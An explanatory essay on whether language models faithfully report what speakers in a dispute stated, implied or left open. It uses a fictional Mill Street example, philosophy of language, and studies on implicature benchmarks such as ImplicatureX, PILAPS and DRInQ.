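# How faithfully language models report what participants in a dispute asserted

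## What a faithful report of a dispute has to get right

A report of a dispute, such as minutes, a press account, or a digest of a public consultation, tells people who were not there what each side said. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of these reports. A faithful report lets readers hold each speaker to what that speaker put forward and nothing more. Writing one is difficult even when the whole dispute is four sentences long.

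Here is a fictional dispute of that length between two residents of a town. Ana says, "Some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure. Is that what we want for the whole town?" Ben replies, "I've seen no evidence that the closure caused it. And the council's traffic count stopped in March." Two reports of the exchange then circulate.

> Report A: Ana said that some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure, and asked whether to extend it. Ben said that he had seen no evidence of a causal link, and noted that the council's traffic count stopped in March.

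> Report B: Ana claimed that the closure harmed shops, and she opposes extending it. Ben denied that shops lost customers and accused the council of hiding data.

Report A is nearly fair. Report B overstates what Ana said and misreports what Ben said. A reader who missed the exchange would have little basis for choosing between the two reports, because both sound confident and match the right names to the right topics. Explaining exactly where Report B goes wrong requires a few terms from the study of language and argument.

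### What a speaker says, implies and takes for granted

An *assertion* is a claim that a speaker puts forward as true and that others can hold the speaker to. Ana asserts that some shops lost customers during the closure, but not that the closure drove them away. Her sentence would be just as true if the cause were a month of rain or a new supermarket. Ben also asserts less in his first sentence than a quick reader will assume. He describes only what he has seen, and does not say that no such evidence exists or that the closure was harmless.

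A speaker can also utter a claim as part of a longer sentence without asserting it, as the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of someone who says that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street. That speaker leaves open whether it is raining. Ben likewise utters the words "the closure caused it" but leaves open whether it did.

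An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out from the words and the context. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term. In the stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She has told him no without mentioning the party. Similarly, Ana's first sentence gives only the timing of the loss, but in an argument about the closure she would have little reason to mention the timing unless she thought the closure had something to do with the loss. Her "some" also suggests that other shops kept their customers, just as "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do.

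Ana's question is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rhetorical questions have the force of assertions, and "Is that what we want for the whole town?" sounds as if it expects the answer no. But Ana may simply want to know. She could add, "I'd still extend it, if the council helps the shops," without contradicting anything she had said. This would be a *cancellation*, in which a speaker withdraws an implicature but not her statement. Linguists use cancellation as one test to tell implying from stating.

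Some implicatures are much stronger than others. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) gives the example of Mary, who is offered coffee by Peter and replies that she does not want energizing drinks at this time of day. She strongly implies that she does not want coffee, more weakly that she would refuse a cola, and more weakly still that she would refuse peppermint tea, with no sharp line between the strong implicatures and the weak ones. Ben's remark about the traffic count also carries implicatures of different strengths. He fairly clearly implies that the evidence on the closure is incomplete. A suspicious listener might also hear a faint hint that somebody at the council wanted the count to end. Report B turns that hint, which Ben may never have intended, into an accusation.

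A *presupposition* is something taken for granted in an utterance. When Ben says that the count stopped in March, he takes for granted that it had been running before. In the same way, "China has stopped stockpiling metals", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Ben's first sentence is similar. The "it" in "the closure caused it" refers to the loss of customers that Ana has just described, so Ben talks as if the loss happened and questions only its cause, but in Report B he denies the loss.

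A *commitment* is a claim that others can fairly ask a speaker to defend, whether the speaker stated it or clearly conveyed it. Philosophers such as Robert Brandom base their accounts of assertion on this idea. They hold that anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to answer legitimate challenges, such as "How do you know that?", and has to withdraw the claim if they cannot. Others can fairly ask Ben how he knows that the count stopped in March, but they cannot fairly ask him to prove that the shops kept all their customers.

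Philosophers disagree about how far a speaker's commitment extends beyond the stated words. Elizabeth Fricker argues that an utterance is not an assertion if the hearer cannot fully determine what the speaker meant by it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records objections from several philosophers. The practical answer for Ana is fairly easy. It would be unfair to quote her as having blamed the closure, though it is reasonable to ask whether she does.

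An *attribution* assigns a claim or position to a particular speaker, as in "Ben noted that the count stopped in March." It can be true or false regardless of whether the claim itself is true. If only Ben said this, a report that attributes it to Ana is false even if the count did stop in March.

Finally, a *straw man* is a misrepresentation of someone's position that makes it easier to attack. In Report B, Ben denies that shops lost customers, which one shopkeeper with a set of accounts can refute, whereas in the transcript he wants evidence about causes, which is much harder to answer. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, treat the aim of refuting an opponent as part of what makes a straw man. A model writing a summary may have no opponent, but its readers may, and they will attack the position as the summary presents it.

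### Four ways a report can fail

Report B presents *an implied claim as a stated one* when it has Ana claiming that the closure harmed shops. She may well think so, but the report is still wrong because it changes what others can blame her for. Suppose that Barb does have to work but is going to Paul's party anyway. By the usual distinction between saying and implying, she has misled Alan but not lied to him. A report that "Barb said she wasn't coming" would wrongly imply that she had lied.

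In a 1999 television interview, Al Gore said, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet", and the story spread that he had claimed to have invented it. In *Wrenching from Context*, the argumentation theorists Walton and Macagno (2009) concede that Gore's words were ambiguous, but argue that in context he was taking credit for promoting the project, and that the retelling turned a possible implication into an assertion.

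Report B's error about Ben is worse, because it *distorts his position* by giving him a view that he neither stated nor clearly implied. Walton and Macagno retell a case from the Netherlands in which a speaker named Kok wondered aloud whether there might be a national service in social welfare, by analogy with military service. The next day's headline was "Kok wants forced labour!" Distortion can also be as small as one missing word. Report B drops the "some" from Ana's "some shops", so a critic can now answer her by pointing to a single shop that did well.

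Neither report attributes *a claim to the wrong speaker*, as "Ana noted that the traffic count had stopped" would. Checking only whether somebody made each claim would miss this error, because another speaker did make the claim. Automatic scoring has a similar problem. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used a toy debate to show that two standard measures penalise a faithful paraphrase more than a summary that swaps two speakers' opinions.

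The remaining failure is *leaving out a speaker or a view*. "Residents heard that some Mill Street shops lost customers during the trial closure" contains nothing false, but it leaves out Ben. Omission is hard to catch from the report alone because there is no wrong sentence to find. Every summary leaves most things out, so an omission is a failure only when it removes a whole side or something that would change how a reader understands the rest.

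Fixing one of these faults can cause another. An editor who distrusts the line about Ana opposing the extension may delete it, and the report then omits entirely what she apparently thinks.

### Why quoting is no way out

Quoting the speakers' own words is the natural remedy, but an accurate quotation can still misreport what someone asserted. During the 1996 US election campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Gore as saying that "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had spoken those words on television in 1992, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim with a straight face, and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. Walton and Macagno treat the case as a paradigm of quoting out of context. The same error can occur in the Mill Street example. The report "Ben said 'the closure caused it'" quotes four consecutive words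 of Ben's but presents him as asserting what he questioned.

The press aide's quotation was a tactic, but this kind of damage can also be unintentional. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. Sixteen automatic systems had produced the summaries solely by copying sentences, or parts of sentences, from the articles. The checkers found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. The most common problem, found in 15.4%, was a word such as "he" or "that" whose referent was missing or ambiguous. In 10.7%, a linking word such as "but", or a fragment of a sentence, lacked the context to complete it. Outright false connections were rarer. One summary of an article about litter on Mount Everest followed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly with "to clean up the trash", when the climbers had died trying to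 reach the summit.

Those systems are far weaker than current models and the articles were news rather than debate, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would fail today. The same fault can still occur, though, because it comes from leaving sentences out. Here is a Mill Street summary made only of copied sentences, in their original order: "Some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure. And the council's traffic count stopped in March." Ben's "And" now adds a second grievance to Ana's, and his doubt about the cause is missing. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the system with the fewest problems was the simplest, which copied only the first three sentences of each article. In a debate, that method would often report only the person who spoke first.

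A report that quoted everything would avoid these faults, but it would just be the transcript. Reports have to compress, which usually means writing sentences that nobody said. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, for example, harshly criticized A. J. P. Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War, and Taylor answered with an eleven-row table comparing Trevor-Roper's versions of his views with passages from the book. In one row, Trevor-Roper says Taylor thought western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands, but the passage opposite neither states nor implies this. Trevor-Roper replied in 1961 that a summary distils many passages, so no single quotation can settle whether it is fair.

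Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, recommend setting a disputed version beside the original wording, as Taylor did. They find his opponent's reply weak overall but think it makes a valid point about summaries. Both men seem partly right, since a summary has to be supported by the text, but the evidence may have to come from several places in it.

A stricter remedy, reporting only what speakers literally stated, would also mislead. "Barb said that she had to work" doesn't tell a reader who never saw Alan's question that she turned down a party. Report A has a milder case of the same fault. It turns Ana's pointed question into a neutral inquiry about whether to extend the closure, so a reader could think she had no view. A better version would be: "Ana asked whether the town wanted the same everywhere, which suggested that she was against extending the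 closure." This gives the reader the implication but labels it as one, so Ana can still disown it. The sentence is longer, and the writer has to judge whether the implication is strong enough to mention. Ana's probably is, but the hint about the council hiding data is too weak.

### Who relies on such reports, and how to check them

British officials use an AI tool called Consult to sort free-text answers to public consultations into themes. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that Consult took around two hours to group more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), demand now exceeds capacity, teams join a waitlist, and officials plan a full rollout across government for 2027.

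English planning authorities have piloted another tool, PlanAI, on responses to consultations about local plans, the documents that guide development in an area. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) explains that one consultation can draw thousands of responses and take weeks to read, categorise and summarise. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the authorities found the tool most useful under professional oversight. Because these summaries need not name individuals, a lost or distorted view is a bigger worry than a wrong name.

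Parliaments are also likely to use models to summarise debates. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tests model-written summaries of European Parliament debates against the arguments in the debates. Models also judge debates between other AI systems and mediate between people who disagree.

Someone who wants to check a model's report, in any of these settings, can work in this order:

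1. Before reading the report, list from the transcript what each speaker stated, implied, asked or left open. This list is the *answer key*.
2. Look for implied content that the model has reported as stated.
3. Look for straw men, comparing each reported position with the speaker's own words.
4. Over the whole debate, score whether claims sit with the right speakers, who or what is missing, and whether the sides get even treatment.

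The answer key, which records what each participant asserted, has to be written before its writer sees the model's report. Someone who has already read in the report that Ben accused the council of hiding data will easily read an accusation into "the council's traffic count stopped in March".

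## Deciding what each participant asserted, implied or left open

To make an answer key, someone goes through the transcript sentence by sentence, lists the claims that a fair report could attribute to each speaker, and labels each claim. The hardest choice is usually between "stated" and "implied", which determines whether a report can use "Ana said" or needs weaker wording.

### Saying and implicating

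The distinction comes from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). What someone says, in Grice's sense, is close to the conventional meaning of the words but also depends on context. To know what a speaker said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer has to know who "he" is, when the speaker was talking, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a workshop tool. Writing the key therefore starts with filling in these details. Ben's "I've seen no evidence that the closure caused it" goes in as "Ben has seen no evidence that the trial closure caused some Mill Street shops to lose customers", which is what he said in Grice's sense, although he didn't use those exact words.

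Implicatures take more work. Grice assumes that people in a conversation are normally cooperating, and sorts what they expect of each other into four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

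When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer works out what the speaker must be thinking for the remark to fit. In one of Grice's examples, a tutor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The tutor must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy. In another, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The best explanation for the vague answer is that the speaker doesn't know which town and won't name one without evidence.

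Grice requires that a hearer be able to spell out an argument of this kind, even if in practice they grasp the implicature at once. So whoever labels a claim "implied" in the key should write the argument beside it in a sentence, and drop the claim if they can't find one.

The cancellation test then separates implied claims from stated ones. In Grice's later wording, quoted in *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018), a speaker can explicitly cancel an implicature by adding "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p". Ana can say, "Some shops lost customers during the trial closure, but I don't mean to imply that the closure caused it," but she would contradict herself if she said, "Some shops lost customers during the trial closure, but no shop lost any." So she stated that some shops lost customers, but not that the closure caused it.

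Passing this test shows only that the speaker didn't state the claim, not that they implied it. Ben could also add "but I don't mean to imply that the council is hiding data", or "that the mayor is left-handed", and neither addition would show that he had implied either claim. The key therefore needs the written argument as well.

Cancelling an implication does not always convince the listener. In an example adapted by Mazzarella and colleagues, Mary fears that her husband is having an affair. Her friend Susy tells her that she saw him at the cinema with a woman. The woman was his sister, whom Susy knows well. Susy can insist without contradicting herself that she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe her. So an implied claim may still belong in the key even if the speaker could withdraw it.

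Linking words such as "therefore" are hard to classify under this scheme. Grice thinks that someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to the man's bravery following from his being English, but prefers not to count this as part of what the speaker said. Unlike Grice, it seems better for a key to label such links as stated. If Ana had said, "The council closed the street, and therefore some shops lost customers," she could not disown the causal claim without taking back the word "therefore".

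### Claims that don't look like statements

People who are arguing often make claims through questions and commands. Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, studied this in the 2016 US presidential debates and in Reddit comments on them. In an example of their own, someone objects to veganism by asking, "Well, don't vegan diets lack essential nutrients, though?", which asserts that they do. Jo and colleagues wrote 94 rules for turning questions like this into claims. The rules couldn't separate questions that have the same form but opposite meanings, such as "Would you ...?", which can convey either that you would or that you wouldn't, depending on the context.

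Ana's question depends on context in the same way. If she had just said that trade had doubled, "Is that what we want for the whole town?" would seem to invite a yes instead of a no. Jo and colleagues replace a rhetorical question with the claim behind it, which suits their purpose of mapping arguments. A key for checking reports should include both the question, labelled "asked", and her apparent opposition, labelled "implied". If it included only the claim, a report that correctly says "Ana asked" would match nothing in the key.

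According to one theory, an *imperative* of the form "Do X" conveys that X should happen. Jo and colleagues tested this on 191 sentences that a parser had identified as imperatives, and found that adding "should" preserved the meaning of 74% of them. Many of the failures, such as "Thank you", weren't real imperatives. About the argument itself, 80% of the claims that the rule produced were relevant. The rule works badly when the verb is only rhetorical. "Look at how unethical the meat production industry is" asserts that the industry is unethical, rather than recommending that anyone look at it. The cancellation test correctly classes this claim as asserted, because a speaker who added "but it isn't unethical" would contradict themselves.

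With *reported speech*, the key has to show whose claim it is. In another of Jo and colleagues' examples, "Environmental scientists proved that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%", the speaker puts forward the figure and cites the scientists to support it. But speakers also report a view in order to attack it, as Gore did with the tobacco company scientists. One test is whether the speaker could go on to reject the reported claim. They couldn't after "proved that", but they could after "some scientists claim that", in which case the key should list only that the speaker attributed the claim to the scientists.

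Conditions are also easy to omit. One sentence from the debate material says that Jeb Bush promised 19 million new jobs if he served two terms as president. The annotators left the "if" clause out of the promise, and Jo and colleagues suggest that it probably belonged there. A report based on the shorter version would present Bush's promise as unconditional.

*Hedges* such as "I think" or "as far as I know" are part of the claim, so the key includes them. It includes Ben's "I've seen" for the same reason.

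*Presuppositions* need a note beside the sentence that carries them. Ben can't say that the traffic count stopped in March and add that it had never been running. But he could still withdraw the assumption that the shops lost customers by saying, "I've seen no evidence that the closure caused it, or that it happened at all." The note should record that he took the loss for granted. A report may fairly say that he didn't dispute the loss, but it shouldn't say that he confirmed it.

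### Claims left between the lines

Arguments usually have *unstated premises*, and sometimes an unstated conclusion. In the coffee example from Unger and Buschmeier, Peter can take Mary's remark as a refusal only if he supplies the premise that coffee is an energizing drink. Both the premise and the refusal are implicatures.

In a dispute, several premises of different strength could often fill the same gap. Grice gives the example of a driver who has run out of petrol and a passer-by who says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implicates that the garage is open, "or at least may be open". A key should likewise use the weakest premise that makes the step work. Ana's remark makes sense if the closure had something to do with the lost customers. It doesn't require that the closure was the only cause, or that closing a street always harms its shops, which Ben could refute with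 a single counterexample.

*Insinuation* is harder because the speaker may want the message to be deniable. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, describes it as saying something innocuous to convey something riskier, as when a mobster admires a shop and adds that it would be a shame if something happened to it. If challenged, the speaker can claim to have meant only the harmless part. Fricker thinks that nobody can ever hold a speaker to an insinuation, because the speaker can always lie about private intentions. Camp disagrees, arguing that a denial is plausible only if there is another reasonable reading, one that fits the words and the conversation so far and would make the remark at least minimally cooperative. If every reasonable reading commits the speaker to the message, the speaker is answerable for it.

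Ben is fairly clearly responsible for implying that the evidence from the traffic count is incomplete. The council may have stopped counting in March because it ran out of money, because it had always planned to stop then, or because it had something to hide. Whichever is true, the count doesn't cover the months after March. Only the last explanation involves hiding anything, and nothing in the transcript favours it.

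Camp also discusses the testimony of James Comey, the former FBI director, about a private conversation in which President Trump said of Michael Flynn, "I hope you can let this go." Comey agreed with a senator that these words were not an order, but said he had taken them as a direction, partly because the two men were alone and the speaker was the president. Whether or not Comey read Trump correctly, his testimony is a good model for the key, which puts the words on one line and the apparent message on another, with the reasons for hearing it that way.

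### Answering for words or for meaning

People disagree about how far speakers are responsible for what they imply. One view is that they are responsible only for what they literally say, and US perjury law comes close to this. In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified at a bankruptcy hearing that he had no Swiss bank accounts. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had one, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

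The Court accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably take Bronston to have denied having a personal account. But the perjury statute covers only what a witness states, and a lawyer who gets an evasive answer can ask another question. Neither reason applies well to reports of debates, which carry no criminal penalties and whose readers can't question the speakers. In a footnote, the Court contrasts witnesses with people accused of fraud, who can be punished for misleading with true statements because they generally choose for themselves what to say. Speakers in a debate are more like people accused of fraud in this respect.

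The U.S. Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans from a bank, totaling $219,000, but told a loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held that a ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in answer to "did you borrow $269,000?", and the Court agreed that some context matters. So even on a strict view, the person writing the key has to consider which question the speaker was answering.

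The rival view is that speakers are responsible for what they clearly conveyed. As Harris explains in *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (2019), Bart Geurts argues that performing a speech act means taking on a social commitment, while his opponents define speech acts by how the speaker intends to affect the hearer. Geurts also explains implicatures in terms of commitments. His approach is easier to apply to a transcript, because a transcript shows what people could fairly expect of a speaker but not what the speaker privately intended.

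Experiments on how people assign commitment give some support to both sides. Mazzarella and colleagues recruited 291 people online, and each read one of four workplace stories in which two coworkers pass on the same wrong information. In one story, a projector is missing. Adam says, "Louis removed it," while Joe says only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." In fact, somebody had misplaced the projector. Readers then chose which coworker to give a demeaning project and which to ask for advice about a kindergarten.

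Of the 41 readers who compared a colleague who stated the false claim with one who implied it, 30 (73%) preferred to trust the one who implied it. In a repeat of the experiment, 35 of 50 did. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in whom readers chose to punish. Speakers who presupposed the false claim lost about as much trust as those who stated it, which supports holding speakers responsible for what they presuppose.

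Hedging affected readers' judgments at least as much as implying did. When one colleague was sure and the other said "I think" and "I'm not sure", 31 out of 37 readers preferred to trust the unsure one, and 27 chose to punish the sure one. A report that drops a hedge may therefore change how committed a speaker seems as much as one that turns a hint into a statement. All these readers had to pick one of two speakers, though, so the results show only whom they blamed more, and they may have blamed the other speaker too.

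Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, found much less difference between implying and stating a promise. In their second study, 294 people each read one version of a short story and rated the speaker on a six-point scale. In one story, Thomas invites James to a party and says everybody has to bring food. James replies, "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings nothing. In another version, James explicitly says he will bring food.

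Readers gave similar answers in both cases about whether the speaker owed an apology and whether they would rely on him in future. They were somewhat more likely to say he had broken a promise if the promise was explicit, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). It mattered more whether anyone had been counting on him. If there was going to be enough food anyway, readers judged him more mildly on all three questions, even though he had promised explicitly.

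These results may differ because giving someone wrong information is not the same as letting down someone who was relying on you. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) mention another possible explanation, that implying something can commit a speaker as much as stating it, but audiences have more trouble telling what the speaker is committed to. That can't fully explain the projector result, because Mazzarella and colleagues counted only readers who agreed Joe had meant that somebody removed the projector. The experiments suggest that the key should include implied claims but keep them separate from stated ones.

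### Is there a line between said and implied?

All of this assumes that people can tell what a speaker said from what the speaker implied. Camp denies that the two differ in kind, partly because hearers need context to understand both. In an example from Bonalumi and colleagues, a speaker says "It's 7.30". If both people know that the hearer has a train to catch at 7.32, the speaker is probably committed to the exact minute, but otherwise only to a time near it. They also treat the "not all" in "I ate some of the cookies" as in effect part of what the speaker says, which would apply to Ana's "some shops" too.

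The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue that a report of the form "A said that p" can be true even if p doesn't match the literal content of A's sentence. Suppose Ben says that the traffic count stopped in March, and the official who ran the count always calls it the spring survey. A colleague could truthfully tell her, "Ben said that your survey stopped in March," although Ben never mentioned a survey or whose it was. Whether such a report is acceptable depends partly on who is listening and why. If Cappelen and Lepore are right, a report that Ana said the closure harmed shops isn't necessarily wrong just because her sentence doesn't literally mean that.

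One answer is to use graded labels instead of a simple choice between said and implied:

- **Stated:** the speaker couldn't reject the claim without contradicting their own words in context.
- **Clearly implied:** the speaker could reject it without contradiction, but every reasonable reading of the remark includes it.
- **Probably implied:** the most natural reading includes it, but another reasonable reading doesn't.
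- **Unsupported:** nothing in the words or the context favours it.

Grading works well for implicatures, which differ in strength by small steps. Two people who grade a claim one step apart still roughly agree about it. Grading also gives a workable answer about whether someone who says "some" has asserted "not all". After saying "some", Ana could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself, so she has at most implied "not all".

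The boundary between "stated" and "clearly implied" still has to be fairly sharp, because strict precision counts only stated claims. The contradiction test handles many of the paraphrases that Cappelen and Lepore have in mind. Ben couldn't stand by his own words and reject the version the official heard without contradicting himself, so that version counts as stated. Ana could stand by every word she said and still deny that the closure harmed anyone, so the claim of harm doesn't count as stated. Cappelen and Lepore may well be right about casual reports between people who share the background, but readers who weren't at the debate lack that background, so a report for them has to meet a stricter standard.

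It is sometimes unclear whether a report describes something a participant stated. Suppose Ana said that some shops lost customers, and a report says that, according to her, they "suffered". Losing customers normally hurts a shop, but a shop could lose a few people who only browse and still sell just as much. Reasonable people will differ on such cases, and grades can't settle them. The best available response is to score the report both ways and say whether the result changes.

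### The key for Mill Street

With these labels, the dispute between Ana and Ben comes out as follows.

| Speaker | Claim or question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure. | Stated | She can't withdraw it without taking back her words. |
| Ana | The closure had something to do with the loss. | Clearly implied | Otherwise the timing would be irrelevant. |
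| Ana | Is that what we want for the whole town? | Asked | It is a question, whatever answer she expects. |
| Ana | The town should not extend the closure. | Probably implied | The question seems to expect a no, but she may want to hear other views. |
| Ben | He has seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss. | Stated | The claim is only about what he has seen. |
| Ben | The council's traffic count stopped in March. | Stated | He can't withdraw it without taking back his words. |
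| Ben | The evidence on the closure is incomplete. | Clearly implied | Every reasonable reading of the remark about the count includes it. |

This makes three statements and one question. A note beside Ben's lines records that he assumed the shops lost customers and the count was running before March. He left open whether the town should extend the closure.

Report B is easy to check against this key. Both of its claims about Ana roughly match lines labelled as implied, and neither of its claims about Ben has any support.

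Two people who code this dispute separately may not produce identical keys. When annotators wrote down the claims in the debates that Jo and colleagues used, their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People can disagree even more about implicatures. In the projector experiment and the others like it, the researchers wrote each remark to carry one particular implication, but 130 of the 210 people who read such a remark did not confirm that the speaker had meant that implication. That number is high, although some of them may have been less willing to confirm it because they had already learned that the implied claim was false.

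At least two people should write the key without seeing the report or each other's labels. They can then compare their reasons. Some differences will be slips, such as a missed "some", which they can fix by rereading the transcript. Others will come from gaps in the instructions. For example, if one person labels all rhetorical questions as statements and the other doesn't, they need to agree on a rule and apply it to the whole transcript again.

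The remaining disagreements may come from ambiguity in the dispute itself. Suppose one annotator thinks Ben implied that the closure did not cause the loss, while the other thinks he only wanted to see evidence first. Both readings are reasonable, so the key should record both labels and mark the claim as disputed. A majority vote among three annotators would hide this ambiguity by producing a single label. A report that "Ben said the closure wasn't to blame" is wrong on either reading, because neither annotator thinks he stated it. Disagreements over whether a claim was stated or only implied matter more, so they deserve most of the annotators' time.

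Asking speakers what they meant can help, but their answers aren't always decisive. On Camp's account, what a remark implies depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take it, and people sometimes change their minds or regret what they implied. If Ana later says that she had nothing against extending the closure, a report should include her clarification, but the key should still show that her question sounded like opposition when she asked it.

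## Testing whether a model reports implied content as stated

A model can go wrong with Ana's remark about the shops in two ways. It may fail to understand that she thinks the closure had something to do with the lost customers, or it may understand this but mislabel it as something she said. A model that is good at picking up hints has more opportunities to make the second mistake.

Most published tests measure only whether a model understands what was implied. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues gave models a question and an indirect reply, and had them choose whether the reply meant yes or no. If Alan asks whether Barb is going to the party and she answers "I have to work", the right choice is no. A model that chooses no earns the point even if it would wrongly report that "Barb said she wasn't coming", because the test doesn't require a report.

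### Following a speaker who takes a hint back

In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when a speaker withdraws an implicature. Their dataset, ImplicatureX, has 271 items, each containing a remark, a belief it implies, and a follow-up that cancels or weakens that belief. In 46 items, the word "some" suggests "not all". Another 31 come from newspaper articles in which the reader must infer the causal link between two sentences, 144 are short exchanges from earlier test sets, and 50 come from recorded telephone conversations. In one telephone item, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family golfs near home, and then adds that the house is taking up time.

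The model reads the conversation and a proposed interpretation, and answers "True" or "False". The researchers treat the probability of "True" as a measure of how strongly the model holds the belief. They read it directly from open models, and estimate it for OpenAI's models by asking ten times. If P(b | u) is the probability of "True" for belief b after remark u, and v is the follow-up, the three scores are:

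- *Recognition*: the share of items where P(b | u) is above one half.
- *Cancellation*: the share where P(b | u, v) is lower than P(b | u).
- *Belief update*: the share where both hold.

Any fall counts as a cancellation, so a model that goes from 0.95 to 0.94 passes, even though its answer would still be that the speaker meant the claim. But someone writing a report has to either drop the claim or say that the speaker withdrew it.

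For comparison, 90 people rated the likelihood of each belief on a seven-point scale. On the telephone items, they recognised 78% of the implicatures, while the best of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. On belief update, people scored 72% and the best of the largest models scored 40%. The gap in recognition was smaller on the short exchanges from earlier test sets, at 91% against 81%.

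The full results favour people less clearly than these figures do. Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, matched people at 78% on recognition in the telephone items, while GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, recognised only 44%. Gemma 3 4B reached 54% on belief update. The scores are also imprecise, since with 50 items a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

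A control experiment helps explain the odd ranking. The researchers removed the conversation and asked each model whether the belief was true. Gemma 3 4B answered "True" on 92% of the telephone items, compared with 70% when it was shown the conversation. "True" is the right answer to every recognition item, so a model that always answers "True" scores 100% without understanding anything. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100% on the "some" items without seeing the remark. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on went from 20% without the telephone conversation to 44% with it, so it was at least using the conversation.

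GPT-5.4's low score may also reflect caution. The model must judge whether the interpretation "is true or false", and a careful reader could answer "False" because the speaker never said that the family golfs near home. The benchmark marks that answer wrong, but the same caution would keep a model from reporting that a speaker said something she only implied. A third option, "implied but not said", would distinguish a cautious model from one that missed the implication.

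The cancellation scores have a related problem. The researchers also tried blunt follow-ups of the form "I don't mean to imply that...". On the telephone items, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning became less confident in 88% of cases, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so in only 50%. If GPT-5.4 had already answered "False" all ten times before it saw the follow-up, its confidence could not fall, so the lower figure may not mean that it ignored the follow-ups. Ignoring them would be alarming in a model that summarises debates.

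### Reading too little and too much into a remark

Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems because the model has to pick the best of several readings. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compiled 1,886 such items in English and Mandarin, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests and other kinds of non-literal meaning. Some use short scenarios that researchers wrote, and others use longer dialogue from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*.

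All eight models in the main comparison did worse on the sitcom dialogue. On English items where a speaker breaks one of Grice's maxims to imply something, average accuracy fell from 68% to 53%. The models took the remark at face value in 65% of their errors on those sitcom items, while native speakers did so in 60% of theirs. The difference was larger for irony and humour.

But Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better than the average. It scored 87% on the maxim items from the English sitcom, where ten native speakers averaged 79%, and it also beat them on irony and humour. So when a current model reports a hint badly, the cause may not be a failure to understand it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 are no longer the newest models, so a tester should use these studies to find out where errors occur rather than how often to expect them.

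Questions like Ana's need a different kind of test, because the same words can be a request, a rebuke or a real question. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and varies the scene around it. In one scene, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?" The intended reading, "Please close the window," is one of five options. The other four, including the literal reading, would fit the question in other circumstances.

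On a subset of 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3, the best of twelve models, chose the majority human reading 67% of the time. Individual people chose it 88% of the time. The researchers selected these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions. Testers can learn more from the kinds of error a model makes than from its score.

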